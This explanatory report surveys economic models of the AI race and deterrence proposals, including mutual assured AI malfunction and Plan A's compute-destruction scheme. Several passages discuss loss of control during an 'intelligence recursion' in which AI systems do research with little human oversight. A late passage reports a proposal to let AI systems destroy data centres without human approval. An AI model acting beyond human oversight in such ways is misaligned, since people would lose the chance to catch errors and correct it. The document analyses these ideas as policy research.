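Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety, with the other numbers unchanged. With no lag, breaking the agreement is worth 0.345, less than the 0.40 from pacing. Under the paper's formula, this value reaches 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61 units of time, and pacing fails at any longer lag. With a lag of 0.61, the cheater's profits are 84% higher than under pacing by the time the rival's response takes effect. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can hold with a lag of any length.

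Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR. In the 2016 model, knowing more about rivals tended to raise the risk, but the teams in that model chose a safety level only once. Firms that can respond to each other need that information to tell when a rival has broken an agreement.

Transparency has a more mixed effect in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another model by the same economists. The paper starts from remarks that Hassabis and Amodei made in January 2026. Both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. In the model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops,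 whatever the danger. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational rather than this type.

The hazard in the model is high enough that rational firms would stop at once if they fully trusted each other. With low trust, in every equilibrium the firms race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop together immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first and wait for its rival to notice, and two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

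Faster news of a stop makes it safer to stop first. It also means a firm loses less by breaking a plan to stop together, because it can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, they cannot stop racing. Below about 0.56, they can stop again because stopping first becomes worthwhile.

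Firms need so little trust in this example because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. Partial transparency could undo an agreement because stopping is permanent, so each firm wants proof before it commits. Firms need less trust if the agreement lets them resume when a rival cheats, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

### A rule for every lab and restraint by one

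Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between one lab slowing down and all labs slowing down. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

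| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab follows the common rule alone | 0.06% (its rivals 35%) | – | 57% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. The racing row is therefore an assumption, and the model's result is how the other two rows compare with it. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

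Under the common rule, labs put almost nothing into capability research while their computing power doubles every six months, and they end the period with nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as they started with. A milder rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months lowers the risk only to 47%.

Labs race because each counts only a third of the hazard it adds but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while a cut of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the common rule's pace on their own. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals.

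One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Most of that comes from the lab's own absence. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing lowers it by only about 4 more percentage points. But the labs in Gan's model fix their research shares once and can't offer to stay slow for as long as others do. The model therefore leaves out the kind of conditional restraint that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

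On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main collective step so far. According to Gan, each company agrees to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

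The accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would also race faster. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1%. But the accord doesn't require labs to raise their safety share. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits about each other's hidden progress.

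## Mutual assured AI malfunction as an alternative to racing

The White House accord sets no penalties, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the only punishment for breaking an agreement is that the rival starts racing again. States could make a harsher threat to sabotage the rival's project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Under their strategy, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect others to sabotage it.

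### The argument for MAIM

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. If the first state to build it keeps control, that state may gain weapons that let it dominate every other state, perhaps even by undermining their nuclear deterrents. If the state loses control, the disaster endangers everyone. Either outcome threatens rivals, so they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to try.

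*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the most likely route to dominance as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. A state that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. It would also run a high risk of losing control, because people would barely oversee the systems designing their successors.

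In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that mutual assured AI malfunction already exists between the AI superpowers, because their data centres are vulnerable and none of them would let a rival take over. They also propose ways to make the situation stable, since states that improvise attacks on each other's projects could easily start a war.

Governments show little sign of seeing themselves in this position. Mazarr observes in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that US officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That is probably true, but a secret ability to sabotage a project won't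 deter rivals who don't expect sabotage.

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres, which could lead to a wider war. To keep deterrence stable, states would tell each other which activities would provoke which response. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also open the data centres to inspection, which would help rivals tell such a bid from an ordinary consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will eventually replace much of the spying and sabotage.

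The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a state's economy and armed forces.

### When the threat would deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes its case in words, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a state is considering a secret bid for dominance. It gains G if the bid succeeds and loses L if a rival finds and stops it, while holding back is worth zero. If p is the chance that a rival stops the bid, the expected value of trying is

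(1 − p)G − pL.

The state holds back when this is negative, which means when p is greater than G/(G + L).

| Gain from success (G) | Loss if stopped (L) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 44% |

To stop a bid, a rival must notice it, decide to act, and succeed. If each step is 90% likely given the previous one, p is 73%, which is enough to deter in the top row. If each is 85% likely, p is 61%, which is too low to deter there.

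In an early critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If so, a state that continues and is caught is barely worse off than one that halts, and only near-certain interception would deter states from continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go on, because that state would have to spend resources defending its project and the threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods. These effects would slow a race rather than deter one. A better answer follows from their suggestion that states threaten sabotage mainly over recursion. A state that gives up only recursion keeps its data centres and its ordinary AI industry, which it could lose if a rival caught it cheating. The objection is therefore strongest against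 a version of MAIM that tries to stop all AI development.

### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

Under nuclear deterrence, each side protects enough weapons to retaliate and destroy the other even if it is hit first, so neither gains by striking. MAIM instead depends on a threat to stop an AI project before it is finished, which works only if someone is willing to strike first. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable.

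Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but think critics exaggerate its importance. They offer the United States' effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them. The parallel shows that a strong state will sabotage a weaker one, but the most important case for MAIM is sabotage between nuclear-armed states.

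Anything that reduces a rival's expected losses from attacking, such as weaker retaliation, makes its threat more believable but also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Suppose a rival would lose 10 if a bid succeeded, and 4 from retaliation if it launched an attack that was sure to stop the bid. It gains by attacking once it is more than 40% confident that the bid would otherwise succeed. If it attacks at exactly that level of confidence, six in ten of its attacks will hit projects that would have failed anyway. If it would lose 9 from retaliation, it waits until it is 90% sure, by which time it may be too late. If it would lose only 1, it attacks on a 10% suspicion.

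The two sides also disagree about whether the attack would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects depend on poorly secured laboratories, fragile chip supply chains and huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground. They have the better case when the target is one leading project at a few known sites. Mazarr's objection becomes stronger if a state spreads the work out, which it would have good reason to do under threat of attack.

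Covert sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as an advantage of MAIM, because the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. But they also want early, mild attacks to warn a state that it has crossed a line. The victim of an anonymous attack learns that somebody objects, but not whom to negotiate with or what would satisfy the attacker.

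### Seeing a bid in time

MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can know this. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025, partly because efficient design let the company build it with much less infrastructure than American models needed.

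Arnold describes two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until China had won. More spying would reduce both errors, but it could also help a state steal its rival's methods and speed up its own project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but MAIM can't work unless states solve that problem, because p can't exceed the chance that a rival notices the bid. With G = 10 and L = 5, a rival that notices only 60% of bids can't deter them, however willing it is to attack.

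*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. This is plausible, and inspections would help, but states would first have to get through MAIM's most dangerous period, when they rely on espionage and lack the transparency that MAIM needs.

Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, recursion, and argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

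Deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, but recursion would be harder to see than a power grid failure because it would happen inside a laboratory, where AI might take over research gradually. The policy researcher David Abecassis adds that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years and that, if those are wrong, inspections would let states enforce an earlier red line. Inspections would meet the objection about speed only if they were in place before anyone needed them.

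Uncertainty about a rival's progress could also prompt an early attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state has a reason to strike first if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence and is about to attack the state's own project. That reason is stronger if, as Mazarr expects, the first state to reach superintelligence could block any attack on it, because its rivals could then never stop it.

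Here too, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the pressure comes from superintelligence itself, and that an agreed ladder of responses gives frightened states something milder to do than start a war. The ladder would help in a slow crisis, where a state can try a mild response and wait to see what happens, but in a fast one, a state that starts with the mildest response may not have time to reach one that works. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that a race without MAIM could also lead to early attacks, but they don't show that declaring a policy of sabotage would make such attacks less likely.

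### Delay and dominance

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think MAIM deserves further study but doubt it could stop progress permanently. Destroying data centres does not destroy knowledge of algorithms or chip design. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best systems without huge data centres, and MAIM will have fewer obvious targets.

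Hendrycks and Khoja's reply largely meets this objection, because they claim only that MAIM could hold for some years, until states can move to a system of verified limits. MAIM still has to hold that long. If a state loses little from a failed attempt and can try again, a two-thirds chance of stopping each attempt leaves a 70% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

A deeper disagreement is about what the winner gets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals. An AI fifteen steps ahead might be enough when one step ahead would not be. Large leads are hard to keep because rivals can steal models, imitate them or sabotage the leader. An intelligence recursion might produce a large lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controls the result. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances,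 unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country power over the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI companies are planning for recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong. This explains why a government might prepare for the worst, but it doesn't show that the worst is likely. If winning brings less than dominance, MAIM becomes somewhat less necessary and somewhat easier. A smaller G makes a bid easier to deter, as the bottom row of the table illustrates, but a rival with less to fear from losing is also less willing to risk a war to prevent it.

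Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from a table of payoffs that racing is not in a state's interest. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back therefore has reason to race. A credible threat of sabotage could change this. If it lowered the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, the game would become a trust dilemma.

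### Making defeat less dangerous

Two later proposals from RAND researchers would reduce the fear of losing the race instead of threatening the leader. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

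Mazarr calls a similar proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI, partly by dispersing, hiding and defending data centres.

The RAND proposals would make AI projects harder to attack, whereas MAIM needs them to remain visible and vulnerable. A state that protects its data centres has less to fear from a surprise attack, but its rivals lose their means of stopping a bid for dominance. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether one expects a sudden leap to superintelligence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, or gradual progress, as Mazarr expects.

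Resilience could still make a race safer. If a state can tolerate its rival's success, enmity is lower, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model lower enmity leads teams to take more precautions. But neither RAND proposal limits the pace of AI development, so states would have some reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

### Threats against data centres as part of an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) uses the threat of destruction to support cooperation between the United States and China. The scenario describes "Plan A", which the project recommends but does not predict. The two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by forbidding rapid, automated AI research and making the research at leading laboratories public. They also declare their computing power and let each other inspect it.

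In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the plan, explained how it would be enforced. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country would build its new data centres where the other could seize or disable them, for example in a third country. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending an authorisation code. Destroying this compute would then carry less risk of war than a missile strike on the other country's territory.

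Plan A deals with some of MAIM's observation problems. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which are hard to hide. A secret project using the remaining 1% would advance slowly. If 1% were enough to build superintelligence quickly, the large data centres could build it far sooner, and a world without any agreement would be even more dangerous.

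But the plan creates a new danger if the agreement fails, because it restrains software while computing power keeps growing, by about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion (the rapid, self-accelerating progress that recursion might cause) about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state would then have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days or even hours.

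Even a state that could act in time might choose not to. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. The American project could meanwhile have copied its models and methods elsewhere. Both countries would also keep some chips in storage, and the United States would have far more of them. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction in 2040 would reduce China's computing power from about half of the American total to about a tenth of it. China would suffer enormous economic losses and end up further behind. Fear of retaliation is meant to prevent attacks in nuclear deterrence, but in Plan A it could prevent the attack on which enforcement depends.

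Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan deliberately gives destruction severe consequences, so that governments would use it only against something they feared even more. If the consequences were minor, they might threaten it over a tariff. He concedes that a state might call other governments' bluff if they thought its project was probably safe, and that those governments might be wrong about the project's safety. He argues that the world would still be better off than without the plan, because it would have gained several years to study the risks.

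That defence is weakest where the danger is uncertain. A government convinced that a project will cause a disaster may be willing to give up its data centres to stop it, but one that puts the risk at 10% may not. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but remove the last chance for a person to catch a false alarm.

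The main alternative to Plan A is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let software advance slowly. If the agreement then broke down, there would be less spare computing power for a sudden race. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable option but prefers Plan A, partly because governments that change their minds can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.
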